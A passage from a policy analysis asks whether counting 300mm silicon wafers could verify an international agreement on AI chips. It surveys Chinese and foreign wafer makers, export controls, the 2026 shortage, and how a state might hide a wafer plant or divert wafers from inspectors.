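Xinhua has since grown, and in February 2026 it applied to list its shares in Shanghai. According to GMT8 Press' *Xinhua Technology's application for an IPO on the STAR Market*, the prospectus describes lines for 8,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year in Xuzhou and 10,000 tonnes in Inner Mongolia. It also states that Chinese and foreign customers have approved Xinhua's polysilicon and that its products include polysilicon for 300mm wafers. If every Chinese 300mm fab ran at full capacity on Chinese wafers, the wafer makers would need about 11,600 tonnes a year, well within Xinhua's stated capacity of 18,000 tonnes.

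It is less clear how much of Xinhua's silicon goes into 300mm crystals. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 1.34 billion yuan, which would buy 6,400 to 8,900 tonnes at the prices Chinese wafer makers paid in 2021 and 2022, about 150 to 210 yuan per kilogram. But Xinhua also sells polysilicon for smaller wafers and for silicon machine parts, and prices may have changed. Xinhua's prospectus may also exaggerate, because it has to attract investors. It mentions a purity of 13N for the company's most advanced products, well beyond what Bernreuter thinks anyone achieves.

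Chinese wafer makers still prepare for supply interruptions. The wafer maker NSIG told investors in July 2026 that it signs long-term contracts for raw materials that have few suppliers and keeps safety stocks in case of trade disputes (中国证券报, 2026). It said these materials can be stored for a relatively long time. Seventy-two tonnes of polysilicon would fit in three or four shipping containers, so even a state with no polysilicon producer of its own could store several years' supply before an agreement began.

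Polysilicon purity was a real constraint for China in 2020 and is probably a weak one in 2026. Xinhua's polysilicon may still not be consistent enough for the most demanding crystals, but a secret plant might accept a lower yield from it, since it would not have to compete for customers.

### What a plant for one secret fab would need

中欣晶圆's reported electricity use gives an idea of the plant's size. In 2022 the company used about 533,000 kilowatt-hours per million square inches of wafers, from crystal growing to polishing, or 58 kilowatt-hours per 300mm wafer. In 2020, when its new lines were running well below capacity, it used 104 kilowatt-hours per wafer. A small secret plant would probably be closer to the 2020 figure.

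| What the wafers would supply | Wafers a year | Polysilicon a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100-size dies at 60% yield | 26,000 | 8 tonnes | 0.2–0.3 megawatts |
| A fab starting 20,000 wafers a month | 240,000 | 72 tonnes | 1.6–2.9 megawatts |
| A fab of average Chinese size | 550,000 | 165 tonnes | 3.7–6.5 megawatts |
| All of China's 300mm fabs | 38.5 million | 11,600 tonnes | 260–460 megawatts |

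These figures are averages over all wafer sizes, and a plant that made mostly epitaxial wafers would use more. Even at twice the estimated figure, the wafer plant supplying the 20,000-wafer fab would draw less than 6 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The plant would also need 700 to 1,200 cubic metres of water a day, which would be high for a warehouse but normal on an industrial estate.

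The plant would also need few machines. If each run in a puller starts with 300 kg of polysilicon and takes a week, five pullers could process 72 tonnes a year, using about 240 crucibles.

The book value of the 300mm line at 中欣晶圆 gives a rough cost for a hidden plant. The line's book value was 1.07 billion yuan at the end of 2021, with capacity for 294,000 wafers that year, and 2.41 billion yuan at the end of 2022, with capacity for 1.54 million. Scaling these figures to 240,000 wafers a year gives a cost of 380 to 870 million yuan, or roughly $50 million to $125 million. The real cost would be higher, because book values are net of depreciation and probably exclude some of the buildings and shared systems. Commercial plants cost far more because they supply many fabs. ITIF puts the cost of the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers' plant in Texas at $3.5 billion.

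High running costs would not deter a government either. The first 300mm wafers that 中欣晶圆 sold, in 2020, cost it about 1,700 yuan (about $250) each to make. That was four times as much as in 2022, but each wafer has room for 63 H100-size dies.

Time is a more serious obstacle. 中欣晶圆 was founded in September 2017 and finished its first 300mm polished wafers in December 2019, but its capacity in 2020 was only 40,500 wafers. It did not reach the 240,000 a year that the secret fab would need until 2021, about four years after its founding, even though its predecessor had made smaller wafers since 2002 on a production line bought from Toshiba Ceramics. A government might build faster, but it would also have to hide every delivery, and the secret fab would still have to test the wafers before it could make good chips on them.

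### Where inspectors might notice it

From outside, the most distinctive part would be the crystal-growing hall, which has to be tall because a puller lifts the crystal up out of the furnace. The plant would also have cleanrooms, argon tanks, a pure-water station and wastewater treatment. Solar crystal plants have tall halls and argon tanks too, so in China a satellite image would probably not be enough to tell what a building was for. If the plant made epitaxial wafers, deliveries of hydrogen and trichlorosilane would be another clue, though polysilicon plants also handle both.

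Cryst-growing and wafer-polishing need not happen at the same site. 中欣晶圆 grows crystals, including 300mm ones, at Yinchuan in north-west China and polishes its 300mm wafers in Hangzhou, near the east coast. A secret polishing line could therefore use crystals from a declared grower that under-reports its output. Inspectors who recorded only polysilicon and finished wafers could miss this, so they would need records of crystals too.

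Equipment sales are a better lead, since a new plant needs dozens of specialised machines within a year or two. Inspectors could ask the Japanese makers of grinders, polishers and cleaners where each machine went, but the makers might name an intermediary instead of the final user. Until 2021 中欣晶圆 bought much of its foreign equipment through Ferrotec, which added a 3% service fee, and some of its later purchases went through agents in China. Inspectors would therefore have to trace each machine to the factory floor. If Chinese toolmakers can now make replacements for the Japanese machines, as Hanhong has done with pullers, all the sales records would be inside the country under inspection.

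Supplies would be harder to trace. Wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes, and 中欣晶圆 buys most of its boxes from Shin-Etsu and Miraial in Japan and Entegris in the United States. But a plant next door to its only customer could reuse its boxes for years. People would be harder to hide than supplies. The Shanghai business that made wafers of up to 200 mm before 中欣晶圆 absorbed it had 419 employees at the end of 2019. A secret plant of a similar size would need hundreds of people to stay quiet, including experienced crystal growers whose former employers might notice them leaving.

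China could probably hide a plant of this size, at least from inspectors who relied on satellite images, power consumption and polysilicon sales. It has the pullers, the polysilicon and the trained staff, and a large solar industry to provide cover. This judgement relies heavily on one company's accounts, and there is no real case to test it against. A state without a wafer industry would find hiding a plant much harder, because foreign suppliers would see most of its purchases and it would have to learn crystal growing from scratch. Such a state would do better to stockpile finished wafers before the agreement began. Wafers keep well enough for makers to hold them for long periods. At the end of 2025, about 17% of NSIG's stock of finished products, by value, was more than a year old.

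A secret wafer plant would be easier to set up than a secret fab, which would cost far more and need lithography machines that are much harder to obtain than a wafer plant's grinders. But even if nobody can hide a fab, a hidden wafer plant could supply a declared fab that under-reports its output.

China may not need a hidden plant, since a declared one could report fewer wafers than it makes. Inspectors could compare the polysilicon going in with the wafers coming out, but the losses vary too much for a precise check. At 中欣晶圆, the share of polysilicon that became usable crystal ranged from 65.9% to 68.1% over three years. In a plant making 2.4 million wafers a year, that difference equals about 80,000 wafers, enough for three to four million working H100-size dies. Electricity is an even worse guide, since the company's consumption per square inch fell by 44% in two years. To get a reliable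 figure, inspectors would have to weigh the crystals and the scrap, or count the wafers as they leave the final polishing machines.

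## The five established wafer makers

A state without a large wafer industry has to import its blank wafers, and five companies have long dominated that trade. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are Japanese, GlobalWafers is Taiwanese, Siltronic is German and SK Siltron is South Korean. Their sales records would be the best evidence of how many wafers a state has imported.

### Size, plants and owners

Commonly quoted market shares combine all wafer sizes, so they are only a rough guide to 300mm wafers. Shin-Etsu is the largest of the five. Morningstar's *SUMCO Corp* ranks SUMCO second, with an estimated 22% of the market in 2024. TrendForce puts the combined share of Japanese makers at 52%, which leaves at most 30% for Shin-Etsu if the two estimates have the same basis.

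Company accounts allow a better estimate for two of the others, Siltronic and SK Siltron. Wafer makers worldwide earned $13.4 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026). Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives sales of €1.35 billion, and The Korea Times (2026) puts SK Siltron's revenue at 2.08 trillion won. Each figure is about $1.5 billion, or 11% of the worldwide total. GlobalWafers probably falls between these two and SUMCO.

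| Company | Share of world wafer market, all sizes | Where it makes 300mm wafers | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Etsu | up to 30% | mainly Japan | Shin-Etsu Chemical, listed in Tokyo |
| SUMCO | 22% (2024) | Japan, Taiwan | listed in Tokyo |
| GlobalWafers | probably 11–22% | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Italy, United States | Sino-American Silicon Products (parent) |
| Siltronic | about 11% of revenue (2025) | Freiberg and Burghausen in Germany, Singapore | HAL Trust, Wacker, Sino-American Silicon Products |
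| SK Siltron | about 11% of revenue (2025) | Gumi, South Korea | SK Group, selling to Doosan |

Wafer makers seldom publish their capacity in wafers per month, so inspectors would have to ask for it. The world total is better known, and Schilling, in *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*, puts it at about 9 million 300mm wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 79% of the area of all the silicon wafers SEMI counted that quarter, which is a plausible share.

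Two of the five are changing owners, at least in part. The South Korean conglomerate Doosan has signed an agreement to buy 70.6% of SK Siltron from SK Group for 2.3 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion, as Evertiq's *Doosan acquires 70.6% stake in SK Siltron* (2026) reports. The other 29.4% belongs to SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Joins SK Siltron Acquisition Race*. SK Group also controls the memory maker SK hynix. The Korea Times estimates that SK hynix and Samsung together account for more than half of SK Siltron's sales. Once the sale closes, SK hynix, one of SK Siltron's main customers, will no longer be its sister company. Invoices between them would then be somewhat better evidence, because unrelated firms have less reason to agree on a false number.

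The polysilicon maker Wacker held 30.83% of Siltronic's voting rights at the end of 2025. Its share had fallen to 14.97% by 22 September 2026, according to Siltronic's voting-rights notice, *Veröffentlichung gemäß § 40 Abs. 1 WpHG* (2026). Wacker still supplies most of Siltronic's polysilicon, so inspectors could roughly compare what Wacker shipped with what Siltronic made from it. Sino-American Silicon Products, the parent of GlobalWafers, held another 13.67% of Siltronic at the end of 2025. GlobalWafers' bid to take over Siltronic lapsed in early 2022 because the German government had not approved it in time.

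### How much of world supply the five cover

Evertiq puts the five companies' joint share of the global market at more than 90%, while Siltronic reports that they met roughly 75% of global demand in 2025. Neither specifies whether its figure is a share of revenue or of wafers.

Prices could explain some of the gap. Newer makers, most of them Chinese, tend to charge less, so the five would have a larger share of revenue than of volume. But for 75% of the volume to bring in 90% of the revenue, everyone else would have to charge about a third of the five companies' price for the same area of silicon, which is a very steep discount for a whole group of competitors. It is more likely that the 90% figure is partly out of date, since it was already widely used in the late 2010s, before Chinese plants made many 300mm wafers.

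China's own targets point towards the lower figure. The Korea Herald reports that China aims to get more than 70% of its advanced wafers from domestic makers by 2026. China has about a third of the world's 300mm fab capacity, so Chinese wafers for Chinese fabs would then make up about 23% of world demand, leaving at most 77% for non-Chinese makers. Eswin, a Chinese maker, claims that its expansion will give it more than 10% of the world market.

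The five companies' combined share has probably fallen from over 90% to around three-quarters in less than a decade. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures may measure different things.

A wafer count depends only on volume, and revenue can move in the opposite direction. In 2025 the area of silicon wafers sold worldwide rose by 5.8%, but revenue rose by only 0.7% according to TechInsights, so the average price per square inch fell by about 5%. SEMI attributes the weak revenue mostly to older types of chip, for which demand and prices had not yet recovered. Siltronic sold slightly more wafer area that year, but its revenue fell by 4.7%, partly because of the weak dollar and the closure of its line for small wafers. An inspector who estimated Siltronic's output from its revenue would have concluded that it was making fewer wafers.

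### Whose cooperation inspectors would need

The governments of Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea have authority over the five headquarters. Japan is by far the most important, since its companies supply about half the world market. These governments could order the parent companies to hand over sales records for all their plants, including those abroad. Inspectors would also need permission from other countries, including Singapore, the United States and Italy, to visit the plants there. The five companies together probably make 300mm wafers at around twenty sites, far fewer than the number of 300mm fabs in China alone.

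Taiwan is a diplomatic problem, because most states don't recognise its government and China would object to its signing a treaty. But the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States, and a similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's wafer plants.

An agreement would need all five makers to take part. Records covering 75% of world supply would not necessarily cover 75% of a state's purchases, because a buyer with something to hide would go to a supplier outside the system. Even a small supplier would be enough. At the 2025 average price of about $113 per 300mm wafer, a year's supply for a secret fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would cost about $27 million, which is less than 2% of Siltronic's annual sales. Any one of the five could easily supply such a fab if it stayed out of the agreement.

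If all five makers take part, a new customer spending $27 million a year would be easy to find in its supplier's sales ledger, even though its purchases would be a tiny part of the world market. The bill would probably be higher, because leading-edge wafers cost more than average. A buyer could split its orders between several front companies, but each would have to explain why it was buying wafers without a fab.

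The wafers for a single diversion of one million H100-size dies would cost only about $3 million. Auditors could easily overlook an order of that size, especially if an existing customer placed it.

### Plants in China

None of the five appears to make 300mm wafers in China. Siltronic has only a sales company there, and GlobalWafers has a plant at Kunshan, near Shanghai, that makes smaller wafers. SK Siltron makes its 300mm wafers at Gumi, South Korea. Morningstar lists seven SUMCO production sites, all in Japan, although SUMCO also has a Taiwanese joint venture, Formosa Sumco.

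Every 300mm wafer the five companies sell to China has to cross a border, which makes these sales easier to check. Inspectors could compare the seller's invoice with the export and import customs declarations. If the companies opened plants in China, part of their output would become domestic production rather than imports, and inspectors would need access to those plants to count it.

However, the records cover less of China's supply each year. According to TrendForce, SUMCO's chairman has complained that Chinese chipmakers with strong state involvement have little choice but to use Chinese wafers, even when the quality is not especially good. If Chinese makers supplied 70% of the 38.5 million wafers that China's fabs can use in a year, foreign makers would supply about 11.6 million. Even with perfect sales records from all five makers, the other 27 million would have to be counted inside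 China.

### Export controls on blank wafers

Export licences would give inspectors a second set of records, but governments rarely require them for ordinary silicon wafers. Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United States belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods. Taiwan is not a member but bases its list on the European Union's, which follows Wassenaar's. The main entry for wafers on these lists, 3C001, covers wafers with several stacked layers of a different crystal, but not polished silicon wafers or those with an epitaxial layer of silicon.

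Whether a wafer can be exported freely can depend more on the buyer than on the product. Under American rules dating from October 2022, an exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a Chinese fab that it knows makes advanced chips. This covers an ordinary blank wafer made in Texas, but not automatically one made in Japan or Germany, where the five makers have much of their capacity. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese exporters need approval to supply them. Japan, South Korea and Germany have broader powers to stop exports of unlisted goods, mainly when they suspect a military use.

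These rules were not written to track wafers. Most sales of 300mm wafers to China, for phone chips, memory or cars, need no licence, and a licence system that covers only known advanced fabs would miss deliveries to a secret one. An agreement that relied on wafer counting would need to require a declaration for every shipment, whatever its destination. The cost would be modest, because the five makers already record most of the necessary information on their invoices.

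### The 2026 shortage

Wafer shipments reached 3,756 million square inches in the third quarter of 2026, up 13.4% on the year before, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 13.4% Year-on-Year in Q3 2026* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would total about 15 billion square inches, close to the record 15.49 billion that SEMI had forecast for 2028. Much of the growth comes from AI. Siltronic's chief executive estimates that AI servers use three to four times as much silicon area as traditional ones, as TVN24's *Niedobory podzespołów* reports.

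Wafer makers have less spare capacity as a result. Chen (2026) reports in *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* that GlobalWafers' factories are highly utilised, that the company is negotiating new long-term supply contracts, and that it thinks spot prices could rise in the second half of the year. According to Schilling, Formosa Sumco is running at full capacity for 200mm and 300mm wafers and expects the supply gap to widen.

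But the shortage is recent and uneven. As late as June 2026, capacity from the previous expansion was still putting downward pressure on prices, according to *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online* (Wang, 2026). Siltronic began the year expecting its sales to fall by a mid-single-digit percentage, and had slowed the expansion of its new Singapore plant because demand was lower than it had planned for. It has since raised its sales forecast twice.

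In July, SK Siltron began volume production and customer shipments of 300mm wafers for advanced memory chips from an expansion of its Gumi plant (Wang, 2026, *SK Siltron begins 300mm wafer production at KRW2.3 trillion Gumi plant*). The expansion cost 2.3 trillion won, coincidentally the same as Doosan's price for its stake in the company.

The Korea Herald quotes Chey as saying that it takes "at least four to five years to secure additional wafer capacity", and that shortages of high-bandwidth memory could last until 2030. He may have meant the capacity of memory fabs, which would also limit output, rather than the supply of blank wafers.

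Siltronic's Singapore plant is better evidence. The company decided to build it in July 2021, started operations at the beginning of 2024 and spent 2025 getting important customers to approve its wafers. Siltronic already had a 300mm plant on the same site, yet it took two and a half years to start production and about four to supply approved wafers in quantity. Chey's figure is therefore plausible for blank wafers too, at least for a new plant. 中欣晶圆 needed about as long in China.

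Long construction times let inspectors see a declared expansion coming years before it adds to a state's supply. The same delay also makes stockpiling before the agreement more attractive to a state that plans to cheat.

### Whether a shortage exposes diversion

When a wafer plant is running at full capacity, each wafer it sends to an undeclared buyer is one fewer for its regular customers. A customer may complain, and the sales staff have to explain the short delivery. A plant running at half capacity can make the same wafers and still fill its regular orders, as long as it can hide the extra polysilicon and labour. Shortages also tend to reduce stocks, so there are fewer old wafers to divert.

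A secret fab's wafer purchases would be too small to show up in market data. A fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would use about 0.2% of the world's 300mm wafers, whereas world shipments grew by 5.1% between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Prices and delivery times would not visibly change, so inspectors would need the records of individual plants and customers to detect the fab's purchases.

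A shortage can make those records harder to interpret. Chipmakers that fear running out may order more than they need, build up stocks or buy from unfamiliar suppliers. This behavior looks much like diversion, so an inspector would see more suspicious orders, though most would be innocent.

The market also changes too quickly for an agreement to depend on it. Plants built during a shortage often open after demand has weakened, as some did before 2026, leaving machines idle. Full order books at the five companies are also not evidence that Chinese wafer makers, which would be the more obvious source for a secret fab in China, lack spare capacity.

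## China's 300mm wafer makers

In 2021 the five established companies still made 98% of the world's 300mm wafers, according to *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), a study by the American trade-policy think tank Silverado. Chinese plants have grown so quickly since then that they now meet about half of China's demand. Inspectors counting China's wafers would therefore need the records of Chinese companies as well as foreign ones. The two largest Chinese makers are Xi'an Eswin and National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG), and the smaller ones are Zhonghuan Advanced, Hangzhou Lion and 中欣晶圆 (Hangzhou Semiconductor Wafer).

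### Eswin

Eswin makes only 300mm wafers, so its accounts are easier to interpret than those of companies that also make smaller ones. It made 8.59 million wafers in 2025 and sold 8.07 million, or about 670,000 a month. DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026) reports that monthly output and sales have each since passed one million, and TechNews's *奕斯偉 12 吋矽晶圓單月破百萬片，穩居中國市場龍頭* (2026) dates this to June 2026.

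Eswin's planned capacity is less certain. The company expects to reach 1.2 million wafers a month in 2026. According to Silverado, a further plant announced in December 2025 would raise this to 1.7 million, while DIGITIMES gives a target of 1.8 million. Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026) cites two people with direct knowledge as saying that Eswin plans to add 700,000 a month in 2026 at new facilities in Xi'an and Wuhan. Added to its 2024 capacity of 650,000, that would give Eswin at least 1.35 million, more than its own forecast. New lines also take time to reach their planned capacity. At the end of 2025, Eswin's second factory could make only 200,000 wafers a month, less than planned.

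Eswin's main Chinese customers include the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also sells to Micron, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC, so inspectors can't assume that everything it makes stays in China.

Eswin lost 738 million yuan in 2025, about 90 yuan for every wafer it sold. Its average price was about 330 yuan (just under $50). That fits a distributor's statement in Nikkei Asia's *In silicon wafers, China's emerging local stars rattle global giants* (October 2025) that Chinese makers were offering wafers for $40 or less when the normal price elsewhere was $60 to $80. At Eswin's average price, a year's supply for a secret fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would cost only about $11 million.

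### NSIG

NSIG (沪硅产业) raised its 300mm capacity from 650,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 850,000 in 2025. It sold 26% more 300mm wafers that year, but the average price fell by 8.8%, so its revenue from them grew by only about 15%.

NSIG's revenue gives a rough idea of how many 300mm wafers it sold. Its 300mm business brought in about 2.5 billion yuan in 2025, which at Eswin's average price would be 7.5 million wafers, or about 630,000 a month. The true number is probably lower, because NSIG says it sells high-specification wafers that its Chinese competitors don't, and these should cost more. Even 630,000 a month would be only about three-quarters of the monthly capacity its plants had reached by the end of the year, though some of that capacity was new.

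NSIG lost 1.51 billion yuan in 2025, more than Eswin. Part of the loss came from write-downs on its smaller-wafer businesses, but NSIG also sold its 300mm wafers for less than they cost to make. Depreciation of its plant and equipment alone was 1.25 billion yuan, a third of its revenue. DIGITIMES's *China wafer champion turns to US$1.6B overhaul to stop losses* (2026) reports that NSIG is putting 11.45 billion yuan into Shanghai Xinsheng, its main 300mm subsidiary.

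Losses on this scale make it harder to judge what is suspicious. Where firms have to make a profit, a plant that kept expanding while selling below cost would be odd, and an inspector might ask who was paying for it. In China this is normal now, because the state supports wafer makers generously and they put market share ahead of profit.

### The smaller makers

The earlier estimates of what a hidden plant would need were based on 中欣晶圆's accounts for 2020 to 2022. The company has kept growing. Its *2026半年度报告* (2026) reports revenue of 1.23 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier, and a net loss of 401 million yuan. About 18% of revenue came from abroad, and the five largest customers accounted for 40%.

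One of its newer subsidiaries, at Lishui in Zhejiang province, handles every step of making 300mm wafers, from crystal growing to polishing. The subsidiary's half-year revenue of 203 million yuan would equal about 100,000 wafers a month at Eswin's average price. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, since some of those sales may be to other parts of the group at internal prices. The older line in Hangzhou had capacity for about 130,000 more a month in 2022.

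Zhonghuan Advanced sold 64% more wafers in 2025 than in 2022, by Silverado's count, but that figure combines 300mm wafers with smaller ones. The company is not publicly traded. Hangzhou Lion, a listed company, lost money in 2024, as did Eswin and NSIG. NSIG describes Hangzhou Lion as a specialist in wafers of 200mm and below, although Nikkei Asia counts it among China's 300mm makers.

Estimates of world capacity give a rough total for China. According to Nikkei Asia, Eswin claimed about 7% of the world's 300mm capacity at the end of 2024. If its capacity was then 650,000 wafers a month, the world total was about 9.3 million. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies had 28% of world capacity in 2025, which would be at least 2.6 million wafers a month. Eswin and NSIG probably accounted for 1.6 to 1.8 million of that, leaving somewhat under a million for the other Chinese companies.

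Bernstein's figures have changed a lot, though. In October 2025 its analyst David Dai put China's share at only about 15%. Eswin and NSIG together claimed about 13% at the end of 2024, so 15% would leave almost nothing for China's other makers. Bernstein's later estimate is more believable, but a specialist analyst evidently found Chinese capacity hard to estimate.

### How much of China's demand they meet

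Government pressure explains much of this growth. Nikkei Asia reported in May 2026 that China wants domestic suppliers to provide more than 70% of the 300mm wafers its chipmakers use in 2026, and that chipmakers treat this as an "unspoken mandate". (The headline uses "advanced" to distinguish 300mm wafers from 200mm ones, not to mean wafers for advanced chips.) Nikkei's sources expect China to reach this target, unlike some of its other self-sufficiency goals.

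Chipmakers' customers are also under pressure to accept Chinese wafers. SMIC has asked this of the companies whose chips it makes, and BOE, China's largest display maker, has asked it of its driver-chip suppliers. An executive told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that most Chinese chipmakers had largely switched to domestic wafers once they finished testing them in the past year or two.

Dai estimates that Chinese suppliers met about half of China's demand for 300mm wafers in 2025. Goldman Sachs forecast 45% for the same year, up from 25% in 2022. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different fabs. Goldman's covers every fab in China. Dai's October 2025 figure of more than 50% excluded the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, and his later estimate of about half may exclude them too.

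This choice matters for a wafer count because foreign-owned fabs account for about 700,000 wafers of China's monthly capacity of 3.21 million. The table applies each percentage to that capacity. Where an estimate covers only Chinese-owned fabs, its figure in the table rests on the assumption that foreign-owned fabs buy no Chinese wafers.

| Estimate or target | Fabs included | Chinese wafers a month | Share of all wafers used in China |
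|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 45% in 2025 | all | 1.4 million | 45% |
| Bernstein, 50% in 2025 | Chinese-owned only | 1.25 million | 39% |
| Bernstein, 50% in 2025 | all | 1.6 million | 50% |
| Government target, 70% in 2026 | Chinese-owned only | 1.75 million | 55% |
| Government target, 70% in 2026 | all | 2.2 million | 70% |

On the 2025 estimates, the five foreign companies' sales records would leave out 40 to 50% of the wafers that fabs in China use. If China reaches its target, they will leave out 55 to 70%. The lowest figure in the table is 15 million wafers a year, more than 60 times what a secret fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would need. The sales records could still show that a particular wafer came from abroad, but they could no longer set a limit on China's total supply.

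Customs data give an early indication of whether China is on course. Silverado reports that China imported 839 tonnes of silicon wafers from January to April 2026, probably the least for those months since 2018, although the country now makes many more chips. That weight is enough for at most 1.6 million 300mm wafers a month, but some of the imports will have been smaller wafers. If 300mm wafers made up 79% of the imports, as they do of world shipments by area, China imported about 1.3 million of them a month.

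That is 40% of what its fabs could use at full capacity, so Chinese makers would have supplied the other 60%. If the foreign-owned fabs used only imported wafers, about 600,000 a month were left for the Chinese-owned fabs, and Chinese makers already supplied more than 75% of the wafers those fabs used. China may have met the target for its own chipmakers but not for the country as a whole. These percentages are rough because fabs rarely run at exactly full capacity and some of the imports may have gone into storage.

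Exports are a bigger problem for the count. China exported almost 1,000 tonnes in the same four months, more than it imported. If this were all 300mm wafers, it would be nearly two million a month, which would leave far too few for Chinese fabs. Most of the weight must therefore be smaller wafers or other products. Silverado notes that some products in this trade category don't appear to be for the chip industry, even though China introduced more specific categories in January 2026.

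If inspectors counted the whole weight of China's wafer exports as 300mm wafers, they would subtract far too many from the upper limit on wafer starts, and the limit could fall below the number China's fabs were really using. To avoid this, customs declarations would have to give the diameter and number of wafers in each shipment, and inspectors in the receiving country would have to confirm both.

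### Counting the wafers inside China

Only a handful of companies make most of China's 300mm wafers, so inspectors would have a manageable number of plants to visit. Silverado's survey of Chinese companies making wafers of all sizes covers nine firms that are publicly listed or plan to be. But one government has authority over all the Chinese plants. Two state-backed funds together own more than 14% of Eswin, and government agencies have urged the big chipmakers to buy Chinese wafers. If the government wanted to hide a delivery, it could press both the buyer and the seller to leave it out of their books. An invoice from a Japanese wafer maker to a Chinese fab is harder to falsify because the two companies answer to different governments.

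The published accounts are a useful start. NSIG's figures, for instance, come from its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about its losses, and NSIG's auditor reviewed the answers. The figures are also consistent with each other, since the growth in volume and the fall in price together give the growth in revenue. However, auditors mainly check the finances, and NSIG withholds some details as commercial secrets. Its reply gives wafer prices only as a percentage of the 2024 price.

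Eswin's output and sales show why accounts aren't enough. The company made about 520,000 more wafers in 2025 than it sold, which would supply a fab starting 20,000 a month for more than two years. A surplus is normal for a growing company, which needs stock and sends samples to new customers. Inspectors would have to see the wafers in the warehouse, open some of the boxes, and check the following year that they had gone to a declared customer.

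Spare capacity would also make a diversion easier to hide, as it would at the five established makers. If Chinese makers could produce 2.6 million wafers a month in 2025 and supplied half of a market of roughly three million, about 1.1 million wafers a month of their capacity went to exports or sat idle. Nikkei Asia cautions that utilization and quality will keep output below capacity. The 2026 boom has probably used up some of this spare capacity, but Chinese companies are also building new lines.

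Adding up several companies' production reports can count the same wafer twice. 中欣晶圆 sells some of its wafers to firms that add an epitaxial layer and resell them, so both the seller and the buyer would report the same wafer as finished. Its sales to traders are more worrying than this overcount, because its books then list the trader instead of the fab.

Worldwide statistics would not fill the gap. SEMI's shipment figures come mostly from non-Chinese producers, according to Silverado. Eswin sold about 885 million square inches in 2025, equal to 7% of the world total SEMI reported for that year. If SEMI leaves out most Chinese wafers, the true total is well above the published one, and the five established companies have a smaller share of it than of the published total.

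Factory software would be a better source than accounts or industry statistics. Eswin uses an automated system to locate wafers within its plant, and 中欣晶圆 monitors its machines and production in real time. Inspectors with access to these systems could compare the number of wafers leaving final polishing with the number packed for shipment. They would also have to check that the software covered every production line in the plant.

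### Whether advanced logic still needs imported wafers

Foreign records would remain valuable if China's most advanced fabs still needed foreign wafers. Several people in the industry believe they do. An executive told Nikkei Asia in May 2026 that Chinese wafers can already meet demand for older chips, but that companies trying to make more advanced ones still need support from the foreign market leaders. Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JP Morgan, said in 2025 that newcomers can compete fairly easily in wafers for older processes, but that the expertise needed for cutting-edge chips is very different.

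Park Jae-geun, a semiconductor engineering professor at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that companies such as TSMC are unlikely to use Chinese wafers for advanced mass production, which he takes as a sign that the technology gap remains large. South Korean industry officials agreed, saying that Korean chipmakers may be using Chinese wafers only for testing and evaluation. The Chinese wafer maker 中欣晶圆 concedes that Chinese makers lag well behind the global leaders in areas including accumulated technology and product quality.

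NSIG is more confident, saying that many of China's main fabs have no other domestic supplier of high-end wafers for advanced processes. It says that for some of these products no Chinese competitor has yet passed customer approval. It also says it develops wafers with its biggest Chinese customers while those customers are still working on new chip-making processes.

NSIG wrote this while defending its losses to a stock exchange, so it had a reason to stress its strengths. It doesn't define "advanced", which Chinese companies may use for processes several generations behind TSMC's. Even if NSIG is the only domestic supplier, foreign companies may also supply these wafers, and NSIG doesn't say what share it provides. In the same document, it admits that China is still short of 300mm wafers, particularly medium- and high-end ones.

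The two accounts could both be right, because they concern different customers. TSMC can buy wafers from anyone, so it has little reason to risk its yield on a new supplier. SMIC's best processes are several years behind TSMC's, and the government is pushing it to buy Chinese wafers. SMIC may be able to make 7-nanometre chips on wafers that aren't good enough for TSMC's latest process.

The Korean test wafers are also weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. A fab normally tries a new supplier's test wafers before it considers that supplier's prime wafers, and the process takes one to two years. Eswin made its first small deliveries of test wafers to Samsung in 2025, so Samsung is unlikely to be using Eswin's prime wafers yet, however good they are. Clark Tseng of SEMI said that year that chipmakers outside China were thought to use Chinese wafers mainly for test runs, but that this might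 soon change.

Eswin's account of its market position suggests that China is closer to self-sufficiency in wafers for memory than in wafers for logic. The company says it is the largest or second-largest supplier of 300mm wafers, foreign suppliers included, to a leading Chinese memory maker. At a leading Chinese contract chipmaker, it claims first or second place only among mainland Chinese suppliers. Dai also thinks self-sufficiency is higher in memory. Foreign sales records would therefore be of little use for estimating China's production of high-bandwidth memory, which currently limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than the supply of processor wafers does.

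There is very little direct evidence about SMIC's most advanced lines. Nikkei Asia writes that SMIC, Hua Hong and some companies linked to Huawei are rapidly expanding production of chips roughly comparable to 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre ones, and that some advanced chipmaking would still need foreign wafers. It doesn't specify which lines use foreign wafers or how many they use.

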